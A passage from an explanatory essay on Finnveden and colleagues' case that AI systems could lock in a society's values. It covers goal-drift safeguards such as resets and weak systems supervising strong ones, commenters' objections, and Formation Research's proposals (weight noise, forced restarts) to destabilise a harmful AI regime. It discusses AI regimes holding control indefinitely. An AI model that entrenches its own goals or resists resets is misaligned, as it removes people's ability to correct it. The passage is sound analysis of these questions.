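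Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to limit such changes. Before an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system, give them the relevant facts in different orders and let them discuss what to do. Systems that have learned little could supervise those that have learned a lot. The institution could also keep the systems away from any argument that kept changing their goals. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress so that no new situation would arise.

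These measures have much greater drawbacks than keeping extra copies of a file. Frequent resets make it harder for AI systems to act competently, and a society that stopped developing technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. The paper acknowledges that resetting and testing AI systems in this way could also be seriously wrong if they have morally important experiences.

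### How confident the argument's authors are

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. They think there is a solid case that information could be preserved, but they are less certain that AI systems would keep acting on it faithfully. Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its designers intend, although Finnveden and colleagues expect the problem to be solvable with enough time and effort. They also say they cannot rule out every source of drift.

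They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, unless the society meets an alien civilisation. Their argument that a society could resist outside threats also assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power.

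A commenter on the online summary objects that AI systems could share a flaw in reasoning, just as they could share a hardware defect. The commenter imagines a civilisation that wants to produce as much happiness as possible, where an AI system finds an argument for a new method that appears to be twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but it relies on a flaw in reasoning that is widespread in that civilisation, so the other systems may accept it too. The respondent largely agrees and suggests having many different people and AI systems review the argument, though this helps only if some of them do not have the flaw.

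The same commenter also objects that if lock-in sacrificed 99 per cent of what the future could be worth, that loss would matter more than whether lock-in was technically feasible. Someone else points out that keeping 25 copies of everything would leave only 4 per cent of storage for unique data. The reply is that an institution could protect just a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. That seems right for storage, but it doesn't reduce the resources needed to run factories or prevent harmful learning.

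A critic in the discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* objects to treating error-correcting codes as if they worked at every level of a system. The evidence from storage and voting supports this objection. A code can restore a known string of bits, but it cannot check whether a new plan still serves an old goal.

Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the argument about error correction and treats its conclusion as a danger. It proposes ways to make a harmful AI regime less stable, such as adding random noise to the system's weights while it runs. The group admits this would probably make the system less capable. The noise might also leave the system's goals unchanged, a possibility none of the bit-flip experiments tested.

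The group also suggests building regular restarts into AI systems, so that none keeps control indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues recommend something similar for keeping goals stable. A restart from the original copy removes whatever the system has learned since, including any doubts about its goals. A restart would weaken a lock-in only if other people or systems could take control during the interruption.
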